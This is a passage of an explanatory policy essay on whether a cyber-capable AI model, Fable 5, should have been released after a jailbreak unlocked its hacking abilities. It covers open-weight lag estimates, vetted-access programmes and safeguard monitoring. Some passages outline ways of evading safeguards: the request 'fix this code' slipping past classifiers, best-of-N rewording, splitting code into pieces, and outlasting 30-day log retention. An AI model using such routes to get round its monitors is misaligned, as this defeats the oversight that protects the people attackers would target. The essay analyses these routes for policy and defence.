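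The explanations and tests that Moussouris wants for defenders strengthen the objection. An attacker with the same answers would know where the vulnerability is and why it is dangerous, and would have a test that might well trigger it on any computer still running the old version.

thezvi replies that this leaves the attacker with too much work. Mythos is dangerous because it finds vulnerabilities and builds multi-stage exploits on its own. Someone who has to work out the vulnerability from a repair and then write the exploit by hand gets no meaningful advantage over a user of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Stamos likewise told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it for every security bug. He said that only the Mythos versions could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack.

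These replies make the method look less frightening, but a patient attacker could still submit a large program in pieces. According to these replies, the attacker does learn something, but other models would reveal as much. That is a claim about uplift, meaning what the model adds to the tools an attacker already has. How dangerous the flaw is depends on whether that claim is correct, not on whether the behaviour has defensive value.

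### Useful to defenders, available to everyone

A skill can be essential to defenders and still be too dangerous to offer to everyone, just as hospitals' need for morphine is no reason to sell it without a prescription. Anthropic already accepts this for Mythos 5, which it reserves for selected organisations.

A month before Fable 5 appeared, some members of Congress had asked Cairncross to expand such "controlled defensive access" to AI tools for "trusted defenders", in a letter published by Rep. Latta's office (2026). Officials who take this approach could agree with everything Moussouris says about the value of the skill and still object to a public release.

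She answers in her July post for Luta Security that most organisations will not qualify for Mythos access and that those most in need of help will be left more exposed. A small clinic, for example, may have one person looking after its computers and nobody who could apply to a programme for selected partners. Vulnerable code is everywhere, so this is a strong argument for making repair widely available, but it is a weaker argument for giving everyone a model that builds exploits, because the clinic would rarely need one.

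Moussouris does not ask for that either. She writes that "not all guardrails need to go," only those most likely to obstruct defenders and add heavily to computing costs. She and Anthropic therefore disagree mostly about which guardrails to remove, and Anthropic may have moved towards her position since. *How Good Is Fable 5 for Cybersecurity*, a blog post by the security company MindFort, says that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks penetration testing.

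### What a costly repair leaves open

If every repair harms defenders, Anthropic can leave the flaw in place, repair it and harm defenders, or withhold the model. Moussouris's argument counts against the repair and even more against withholding the model, because defenders would then lose all of it, not just the abilities a repair would remove. An official therefore cannot reject a repair as too harmful to defenders and then order the model withdrawn for their sake.

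The official can still argue that attackers would do more damage with the model than defenders would prevent, and the drawbacks of a repair don't affect that comparison.

So the case for release also needs the claim that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs any risk of attackers using the technique. Kahn reports that Moussouris holds this view. It could well be true of what Amazon found, but it depends on how much each side gains, which the find, fix and test loop cannot show by itself.

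Senator Mark Warner opposed the order without relying on the model's defensive value. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, he accepts that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified, provided the government assesses the risk openly and applies clear rules consistently.

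## The argument that competitors will release the same capability

In her July post for Luta Security, Katie Moussouris also argues for release on the grounds that US export controls do nothing to slow attackers who have access to open-weight or foreign models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's files, so its developer cannot recall it. If attackers can get what they want from such a model, withdrawing Fable 5 takes it away from defenders without stopping the attackers. This argument applies whether or not the flaw itself is useful to defenders.

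People who make this argument may mean that competitors already offer the capability, that they will offer it within months, or that they will offer it with weaker safeguards. Each claim can be true without the others, and they justify different decisions.

### Already, soon, or with weaker safeguards

Moussouris mostly claims that competitors already offer the same capability. She writes that other frontier models would find the same bugs Amazon reported, and that Chinese developers carried on with GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was offline. Anthropic said much the same about Amazon's results after testing weaker models. If they are right, Amazon's technique gives attackers nothing new and is no reason to withdraw the model. But this argument covers only what people have obtained through the flaw so far. It would not apply if a later jailbreak unlocked something no competitor sells.

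Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, made the more cautious claim that competitors will catch up soon. In June, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, he assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open models less than a year behind, so a ban could only delay the problem. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, written in the spring about Mythos Preview, likewise argues that restricting release "only buys time", because OpenAI and Google would probably develop similar capabilities and Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American models within months.

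Anthropic agreed that the capability would spread, writing in its April announcement of Project Glasswing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). But it gave this as a reason to keep Mythos from the public while selected defenders used it. A competitor's release would limit how long a restriction can help, but that is as much a reason to use the time available as to abandon the restriction.

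The same announcement warns that the capability may reach people who are not committed to deploying it safely. Schneier goes further in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published on Schneier on Security after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 in July. He argues that a free, open model cannot have guardrails and that all attempts at control are futile. Just Security starts from nearly the same fact but concludes that safeguards can work if every dangerous model has them, including Chinese open models, and that this will take regulation and negotiation.

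A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards matters less if attackers have a less guarded model they would rather use. Until such a model exists, though, Fable 5's flawed safeguards may be the only ones they have to get past.

### What competitors offered in June

Whether competitors already offered the capability depends on which capability is meant. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after Fable 5's launch.

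It saw no clear leap in finding vulnerabilities. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had reportedly already checked, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Other companies reported much better results, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities for the same money.

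In June, though, no competitor seems to have sold a model that could write exploits as well as Mythos Preview could. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, or standard tests, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of that trend. The uncertainty ranges are wide.

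Moussouris's claim is therefore plausible if, as she says, Amazon mostly got the model to find and repair vulnerabilities. It fails if the officials were right that the technique unlocked the model's full hacking abilities.

Schneier thinks comparisons between models leave out much of what attackers can do, because an attacker can use a weaker model with a better harness, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and can combine several models. He points to AISLE, which used a sophisticated harness and a smaller model to reproduce Anthropic's results in finding vulnerabilities, and to a group that matched Fable's performance with several cheaper models. But someone has to build the harness, and Schneier himself writes that Fable needs much less expertise from its user. A skilled attacker may therefore already have had in June what a beginner could get only from Fable.

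### Estimates of the delay

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, four months earlier. AISI also measured how far models got in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. On that test, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from the previous November, a lag of nearly seven months. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

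In October, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag at six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. They used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that turns results on many hacking benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the calculation. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

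predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises above that for stronger models. Epoch AI chooses the capability values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, so it can compare models that did not all take the same tests. The lag is the time since the best closed model was as capable as GLM-5.3 is now.

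Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured overall ability instead and found that open models lagged by about three months. He took the best open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On December 3, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was Ergo, from Amazon, whose researchers had set off the dispute in June. Ergo had 323 points and was 177 days behind Fable 5, the first model to reach that level.

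AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) reports the newest hacking results, from tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, just under five months after Mythos 5's launch. Dario Amodei had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Moonshot's lag on this test was slightly shorter than the low end of his estimate.

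### Why the estimates differ

The estimates of three months and six or seven differ partly because Raschka measured general ability and Lee and Barry measured hacking. A model can be close behind in general ability but far behind in hacking. By Raschka's method, the original Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at its release. But NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how American and British government testers also gave it ExploitBench, in which a model must build a working exploit for a known vulnerability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

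But an open model can also lag less in hacking than in overall ability. NIST found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, while its hacking ability was similar to that of one from February 2026. How far a model lags in hacking probably depends a lot on what its company trains it to do.

The lag also depends on which rival is used for comparison. Lee and Barry wrote about GLM-5.3 before Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights. Even for a single model, the lag depends on the date it is calculated. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on December 3, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days between. The 64-day figure measures how quickly Moonshot caught up, while the 93-day figure measures how old the best freely available technology is.

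Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mythos Preview existed for two months before Fable 5 was released, so measuring from the public release makes the rivals look quicker than they were.

Finally, developers can prepare their models for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. If that pattern persists, estimates based on public benchmarks understate the lag.

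AISI's five-month figure is the most useful one for a decision about Fable 5 because it concerns the dangerous skill, compares the right model, and measures the time until anyone could download the rival. But it comes from one comparison on three simulated networks, and a company deciding in June would have had to guess it in advance. AISI had warned in July that its earlier results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

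### Safeguards on the competing models

There is better evidence that the competing models have weaker safeguards. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

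Better training would help only a little, because anyone who has the model's weights can often train the refusals away, and the developer cannot watch what they do or close their account.

Some Chinese developers have nonetheless tried to limit the danger before publishing. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. AISI's later result suggests that the model kept plenty of hacking skill, although attacking a network is a somewhat different task from writing an exploit for a given vulnerability.

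### Lost harms and lost benefits

Suppose a rival will soon release an equally capable model. Both the harm and the good from releasing first would then happen anyway, so anyone who discounts the harm for this reason should also discount the good.

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic can release a model today, and a rival will release an equivalent one in three months. Each month that the public has such a model, defenders use it to prevent 10 units of damage and attackers use it to cause 14, for a net harm of 4 units. Without the rival, Anthropic's release would do 48 units of net harm over a year. If everyone would switch to the rival's model once it appeared, Anthropic's decision matters only for the first three months, and its release does 12 units of net harm. The rival's model reduces the harm and the benefit of Anthropic's release by the same proportion, so the release is still a mistake.

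If the numbers are reversed, so that defenders prevent 14 units of harm and attackers cause 10, release does more good than harm with or without the rival. The rival again changes only the size of the net benefit, from 48 units to 12.

The verdict can change only if attackers and defenders would switch at different rates. Let *a* be the share of attackers, and *d* the share of defenders, who would use the rival's model if Anthropic withheld its own. From the fourth month on, Anthropic's release helps only the attackers and defenders who would not have switched, so its monthly effect in the original example is 10(1 − *d*) − 14(1 − *a*). The table gives the effect of releasing the model rather than withholding it for the whole year.

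| If Anthropic withholds its model | Months 1–3 | Months 4–12 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival appears | −12 | −36 | −48 |
| All attackers and all defenders switch | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| Half of each group switches | −12 | −18 | −30 |
| All attackers and half the defenders switch | −12 | +45 | +33 |
| Half the attackers and all defenders switch | −12 | −63 | −75 |

Releasing the model is better than withholding it only if all the attackers would switch to the rival's model and many defenders would not. Even then, Anthropic would do better to wait and release in the fourth month, when the rival does, because it would get the gain of 45 without the earlier loss of 12. A competitor's expected release is therefore a better reason to release at the same time than to release first.

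If defenders switch to a competitor's model more readily than attackers do, the competitor's release weakens the case for Anthropic releasing its own. Defenders would then hardly need Anthropic's model, but some attackers would still gain from it.

Attackers have good reasons to switch to an open-weight model. Nobody monitors what they do with it, and it may also be cheaper. In AISI's July tests, one long run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

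Defenders also switch to other models when they can't use their first choice. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's products kept Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, so it turned to GLM-5.2, as Schneier recounts. The head of the software company Kong told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because the flagship models were too expensive. Switching would probably be harder for a bank that bars Chinese software or a clinic with nobody to install a model. The argument depends on how often attackers and defenders each switch, which these examples and guesses don't establish. Someone who says "attackers will just use something else" has estimated only the attackers' rate.

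### When every developer makes the same argument

Anthropic can say that OpenAI will release a comparable model anyway, and OpenAI can say the same of Anthropic. If both release their models for this reason, both predictions come true, even if each would have preferred that neither did.

A company can reply that its forecast is still correct, and that holding back alone would lose it customers without protecting anyone. That reply is fair if its rivals would act the same way whatever it did.

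But AI developers do influence each other. Just Security and Moussouris say Chinese companies have caught up partly through distillation from American models. A public release gives them a better model to copy. It also shows other developers what is possible. According to Schneier, open-source developers rushed to build better harnesses after seeing what Mythos Preview could do.

The estimated delays therefore apply if the leading companies keep releasing their models. If they all stopped, the followers might need longer, though nobody knows how much longer. Moussouris notes that cutting off Fable 5 did not slow Chinese developers, because they still had GPT-5.5 and other highly capable models. If so, one company achieves little by holding back, but they might achieve more if they all did.

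### The rising baseline

Comparing a new model with those already available can also let the danger grow in small steps. Imagine that officials rate the most dangerous public model at 100 and allow any new one that adds no more than 5. The next model may reach 105, the one after that 110, and the tenth 150. Each developer can truthfully say its model is barely more dangerous than what people already have, so the danger can reach 150 without anyone having decided that this level was acceptable.

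A rule that allows only models no more dangerous than existing ones would not raise the accepted level of danger, because no company could be the first to exceed it. The level rises when the rule tolerates small increases or counts models that competitors are expected to release soon. A company can also contribute to the rise if its safety policy lets it loosen its requirements in response to a rival's release.

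For example, AISI's December result was that the lag had broadly held since July, but openly available models had become better at hacking. A five-month lag behind Mythos 5 has very different implications from a five-month lag behind a model that can barely hack.

One reply is that the baseline rises whether or not a particular company releases its model. Anyone has been able to download K3.1 Pro since November, so withholding a model of similar strength cannot bring back the situation in June. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* already took roughly this view in the summer.

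The reply is right about a single release, which should be judged by how much it adds to what attackers already have. It doesn't settle what a government should allow the whole industry to do. To decide that, officials would have to compare the total danger with a fixed level, such as the danger on a given date, and ask whether society can cope with the total.

### What defenders can do with a few months

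If a competitor is five months from releasing the same capability, withholding a model delays attackers' access by five months. In the invented example, attackers could do the same damage each month no matter when they got a model. In practice, the monthly damage should fall if defenders repair their software first, and the delay would then keep preventing damage after the competitor's release. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for this reason.

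According to Just Security, organisations have for years taken weeks to months to install a patch after its release, so many could complete at least one round of repairs in five months. Schools, hospitals and utilities with old systems may not manage it, because patches are no longer available for some of those systems.

Attackers can also learn from published patches. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this with Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. In one of these releases, an attacker could copy files from a user's computer if the user simply visited a website.

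This result weakens the case for delay less than it first appears to, because the test used an open model from late summer, which attackers did not have in the spring. Computers that had been patched by then were safe from it. The result mainly shows that defenders have to get patches installed, not just written, before a capable open model arrives.

The delay also did not keep the capability from everyone outside the programme, because at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

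The events of the autumn are hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. The weights of GLM-5.3, which he said had reached the same level, had been out for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Then a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", strained the people who respond to cyberattacks. By the end of the month Lambert largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. The chaos had so far affected only those running large digital products. That may be because the danger had been exaggerated, or because defenders had used the preceding six months well.

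Schneier is sceptical of delay for another reason. He accepts that it might be useful if the world used it to agree on what to do about AI, but he sees no institution that could bring about such an agreement.

### Mutual limits on public access

An agreement between competitors would answer the complaint that holding back alone is pointless. In June the AI safety researcher known as davidad argued that such an agreement is more feasible than it sounds if it limits public access but not development. He considers a deal to halt or slow superintelligence development unstable because a company or country could cheat in secret, and by the time the others found out, they might be too far behind to respond.

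An agreement to withhold public access to a dangerous model would be easy to monitor, because everyone can see when a company puts one on sale. A competitor that has kept its own model ready could then start selling it at once. The first seller would have the market to itself for perhaps a few days, which would hardly be worth breaking the agreement for. A promise of the form "we won't if you don't" could therefore hold even between rivals who do not trust each other.

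The line between public and restricted access can be unclear. A company that sells its unguarded model to 100,000 "approved" customers has not released it to the public, but its competitors might reasonably see that as cheating. The parties would have to agree on who counts as a vetted user and how to check. The agreement would also leave companies free to build stronger models and use them internally.

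Open-weight models are a more serious difficulty. The other companies can still easily detect a release, but retaliating no longer puts them back on equal terms with the defector, and it doesn't repair the damage. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers once the others object, but if it has published the weights, copies will remain on other people's computers for good. A single defector can therefore end the arrangement permanently, and the others can only decide whether to release their own models too.

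An agreement would therefore have to stop open releases in advance, for instance by requiring developers to get approval before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. So far the strongest open models have come from a few identifiable companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon, so governments could in principle enforce such a rule. Most of these companies are in China, so the United States could not impose it alone. Lingling Wei of the Wall Street Journal reported in June that American and Chinese officials were discussing AI guardrails, including the danger of open models in the hands of non-state groups. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's attempt to trim its model suggest that at least two Chinese developers see some reason for restraint, but both still published their weights.

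## Releasing to vetted users first

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave its Glasswing partners the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. It has kept to this arrangement since, and its September models were again one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

Supporters of restricted release think the debate over whether to release or withhold a model ignores the most useful options. A developer can give dangerous abilities to defenders first, and to other people later or never. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a limited time for defenders to strengthen their systems before advanced hacking abilities become widely available.

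Vetting also helps with the problem that made Fable 5's flaw look unfixable, which is that a maintainer and an attacker can both type the same request, such as "Fix this code." A company that knows the sender runs security for a water utility can consider more than the wording. And if Anthropic makes the public model refuse more requests, defenders who are refused can apply for a version that still answers them.

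### Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more partner organisations in over 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

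In the same announcement, Anthropic said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it launched Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough for general release. Critics of the launch could fairly ask whether the June 2 announcement was out of date when it appeared or whether the company settled for less than it had wanted.

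Glasswing was still growing in August, in cooperation with the US government and with a focus on critical infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Defenders outside Glasswing can now apply to a second scheme, which used to cover only weaker models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, describes its three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, the successors to Mythos 5.

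| Tier | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

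An individual must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, applicants need evidence that attacking systems is their job, such as security certifications or a redacted report of an earlier test. They must also attest that they run background checks on staff and control the devices they use. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

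All three tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data. Members need separate approval to use the model for their own customers. On November 30, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, an Amazon cloud service, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

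### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI admitted a wider group from the start. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presented the scheme in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's best model for hacking tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals could join through an automated identity check, while organisations that wanted fewer restrictions needed a partnership. In April OpenAI added tiers that gave users stronger abilities if they completed more verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with the release of Mythos Preview to roughly 40 organisations.

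OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains the two main tiers offered under the name Daybreak since August. Daybreak Blue switches off the systems that screen cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security work.

OpenAI compared its access levels on requests for advanced attacks, such as building exploit chains and bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of these requests with the screening on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, because the model still refused nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members can use, completed 95.0%. Preventing misuse for the most dangerous work therefore depends almost entirely on whom OpenAI admits to Red. OpenAI admits approved individuals as well as organisations, whereas Anthropic allows only organisations to use its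 models to write exploits.

OpenAI's contract allows only legitimate, authorised security work by the customer's own staff. The customer may not share its access, and if it breaks the rules, it must cover any resulting third-party claims. OpenAI can suspend an account at its sole discretion, without a refund. A separate government tier excludes offensive operations. OpenAI concedes on the application page that these measures will probably not prevent all misuse.

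Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on November 5 and first offered it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that attackers could use it to carry out much more powerful cyberattacks.

A model may pursue something its user did not intend, even if the user has been vetted. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry this risk, called misalignment, as well as the risk of misuse. It says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio says that the controls that matter are those that limit what the model can reach on the customer's own network.

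### Slowing down attackers on the public model

Anyone can still open an account for Fable 5 and try to get past its classifiers. Anthropic's other measures are supposed to make that slow, unrewarding and likely to be noticed.

When a classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so an attacker gets only what that weaker model would have given anyway. Legitimate users blocked by mistake still get some answer, which makes false positives less harmful and lets Anthropic block more requests. But the fallback works only if a classifier flags the request, and "fix this code" apparently did not trigger one. Anthropic also tells users whenever it switches models, so an attacker learns which wordings to avoid.

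However, an attacker who keeps trying different wordings leaves a trail. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Each version may look harmless alone, but a system that can search all of them will detect the pattern. Espionage and extortion campaigns may likewise be detectable only across many requests.

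Automated systems do most of this searching. A small group of approved staff can read a conversation in some cases, such as when those systems flag it, and a log that the staff cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes unflagged data after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data, so an attacker who spreads the work over several months might escape notice. Monitoring also faces the same ambiguity as the classifiers, since someone who submits a large program in 300 pieces may be looking for a way to break into it or may just maintain it.

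The 30-day rule mainly affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing, since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. Some of these businesses could not easily accept the change, and Anthropic has since softened it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for eligible companies that use Fable 5 in internal applications. The classifiers still check these companies' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic cannot later search data it has not kept.

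A longer-term replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would leave the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that this can protect privacy as effectively as storing no data, while still letting Anthropic police misuse. OpenAI's stated policy is stricter. According to Help Net Security, its more permissive models may come with limits for customers whose data it does not keep.

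A developer can also let customers use the model only through a product. Since August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a tool called Claude Security, which returns a list of vulnerabilities and suggested repairs. Customers never write prompts for Mythos, so they can't keep rewording one until it gets past the safeguards. Anthropic says that the tool scans code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program into their own repository, and a suggested repair reveals where the vulnerability is.

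### When enough obstacles make release safer

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in June that the real defence is a combination of stored data, some knowledge of who the customers are and classifiers that look for patterns. He wrote that Anthropic can find out who is using Fable 5 heavily for hacking if it wants to, and link the activity to that customer's reputation. These measures make an attack harder, riskier and more expensive, though they don't close the jailbreak. He concluded that with enough such obstacles, people are safer with Fable 5 released than without it, and he expected that Anthropic had put enough in place.

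The arithmetic supports his view insofar as the obstacles need not be perfect. In the earlier invented example, defenders use the model to prevent 10 units of damage a month and attackers use it to cause 14. Obstacles that stop 30% of the attackers' damage reduce it to 9.8, which makes release slightly better than withholding. If the same obstacles also reduce the defenders' benefit by a tenth, they have to stop about 36% of the attackers' damage.

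Mowshowitz gives no real figures of this kind, and outsiders can't reliably estimate how much misuse the monitoring catches. The obstacles probably work best against people with little skill or patience. This helps his argument, because those people would also gain most from a model that does the hard parts for them. But a foreign intelligence service has the staff to work around the obstacles.

Mowshowitz was replying partly to Arthur Tellis, who had suggested allowing vulnerability research only on software that Fable 5 wrote for the user or could verify as theirs. That would directly address attackers who submit someone else's code. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic could make it work, and thought it would exclude many of the most valuable projects.

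### Hosted and open-weight models

All these measures require Anthropic to host the model, which means running it on its own servers. The developer of a hosted model sees the requests, can close accounts and can add a classifier on the day it learns of a new jailbreak. If these steps fail, the developer can switch the model off, as Anthropic did within hours in June.

The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded the files. It can publish a version with better safeguards, but attackers will keep the old one. Vetting the downloaders would not help for long, since any of them could pass on a copy. Every flaw in the downloaded copies is therefore permanent, including those that would take an afternoon to fix on a hosted model.

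This changes how much uncertainty a developer can accept. Suppose a model does 10 units of good a month, but there is one chance in five that its flaw is serious, in which case the model does 60 units of net harm a month instead. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after one month of serious harm, the expected result over a year is

0.8 × 120 − 0.2 × 60 = +84

If the developer publishes the weights, the harm continues for the whole year, and the expected result is

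0.8 × 120 − 0.2 × 720 = −48

In this example, the same flawed model is worth releasing in hosted form but not in the other form. Hosted release is worthwhile only if the developer notices the harm within eight months, so a company that hosts a model but barely monitors it loses much of the advantage of hosting.

Withdrawing a model also has limits that the example leaves out. It does not take back an exploit someone has already obtained, and it cuts off every honest customer. A company that earns a lot from a model may also be slow to admit that the harm is serious.

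### Small organisations and volunteers

Restricted release may exclude the people who most need help. Just Security raised this concern in the spring about schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford good defences, and Moussouris repeated it in July. The numbers supported them. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members.

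The rules have since become much more open. A volunteer who maintains an open-source program can apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription. In August, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Under OpenAI's partner programme, a clinic with no security staff can also hire a security company whose employees operate the model and give the clinic the result.

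These changes address much of the complaint about who may apply, but applying still takes time and money. On Anthropic's cheapest paid plan, Mythos is available only for an extra charge. From December 15, Defense Access also requires a phishing-resistant login method, which a small office may not have. Maintainers who work under a pseudonym have to reveal their identity to the company. A public model that can repair code and requires no application remains valuable to all these users.

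### Leaked access

Just Security reported that outsiders got into Mythos Preview through a vendor. Glasswing had only about 50 members at the time, and each new member adds employees and suppliers whose accounts someone could steal.

A stolen Mythos account is also more useful to an attacker than most jailbreaks of Fable 5, because the model's hacking safeguards are already lifted. A developer that releases the model without these safeguards only to vetted users, and withholds the one that has them, therefore leaves the larger danger in place.

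Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened account security. Anthropic's two higher tiers require company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Much of this relies on customers' own attestations. If an intruder does get into an account, the company still hosts the model and can cut off access once it notices. Stolen weights would be far worse, because the thief could run the model without the company.

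### Who decides who may defend themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide which organisations may use their most powerful defensive tools, and both can revoke that access. Glasswing's launch partners include some of the largest technology companies. A smaller competitor that has to wait for access will have less secure products in the meantime. Just Security warns that other organisations may then move to services run by the few trusted companies, which would further concentrate responsibility for security.

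Governments also influence which users are selected. In the spring, the White House reportedly opposed a plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing, while European allies asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. The White House evidently relented, since Anthropic added about twice as many organisations in June after working with the government.

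Ten days later, the export controls suddenly ended some users' access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that early testers including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost it. A US official told the journalist Shashank Joshi that the National Security Agency's testers also lost access, because their authority to use Mythos came through Glasswing.

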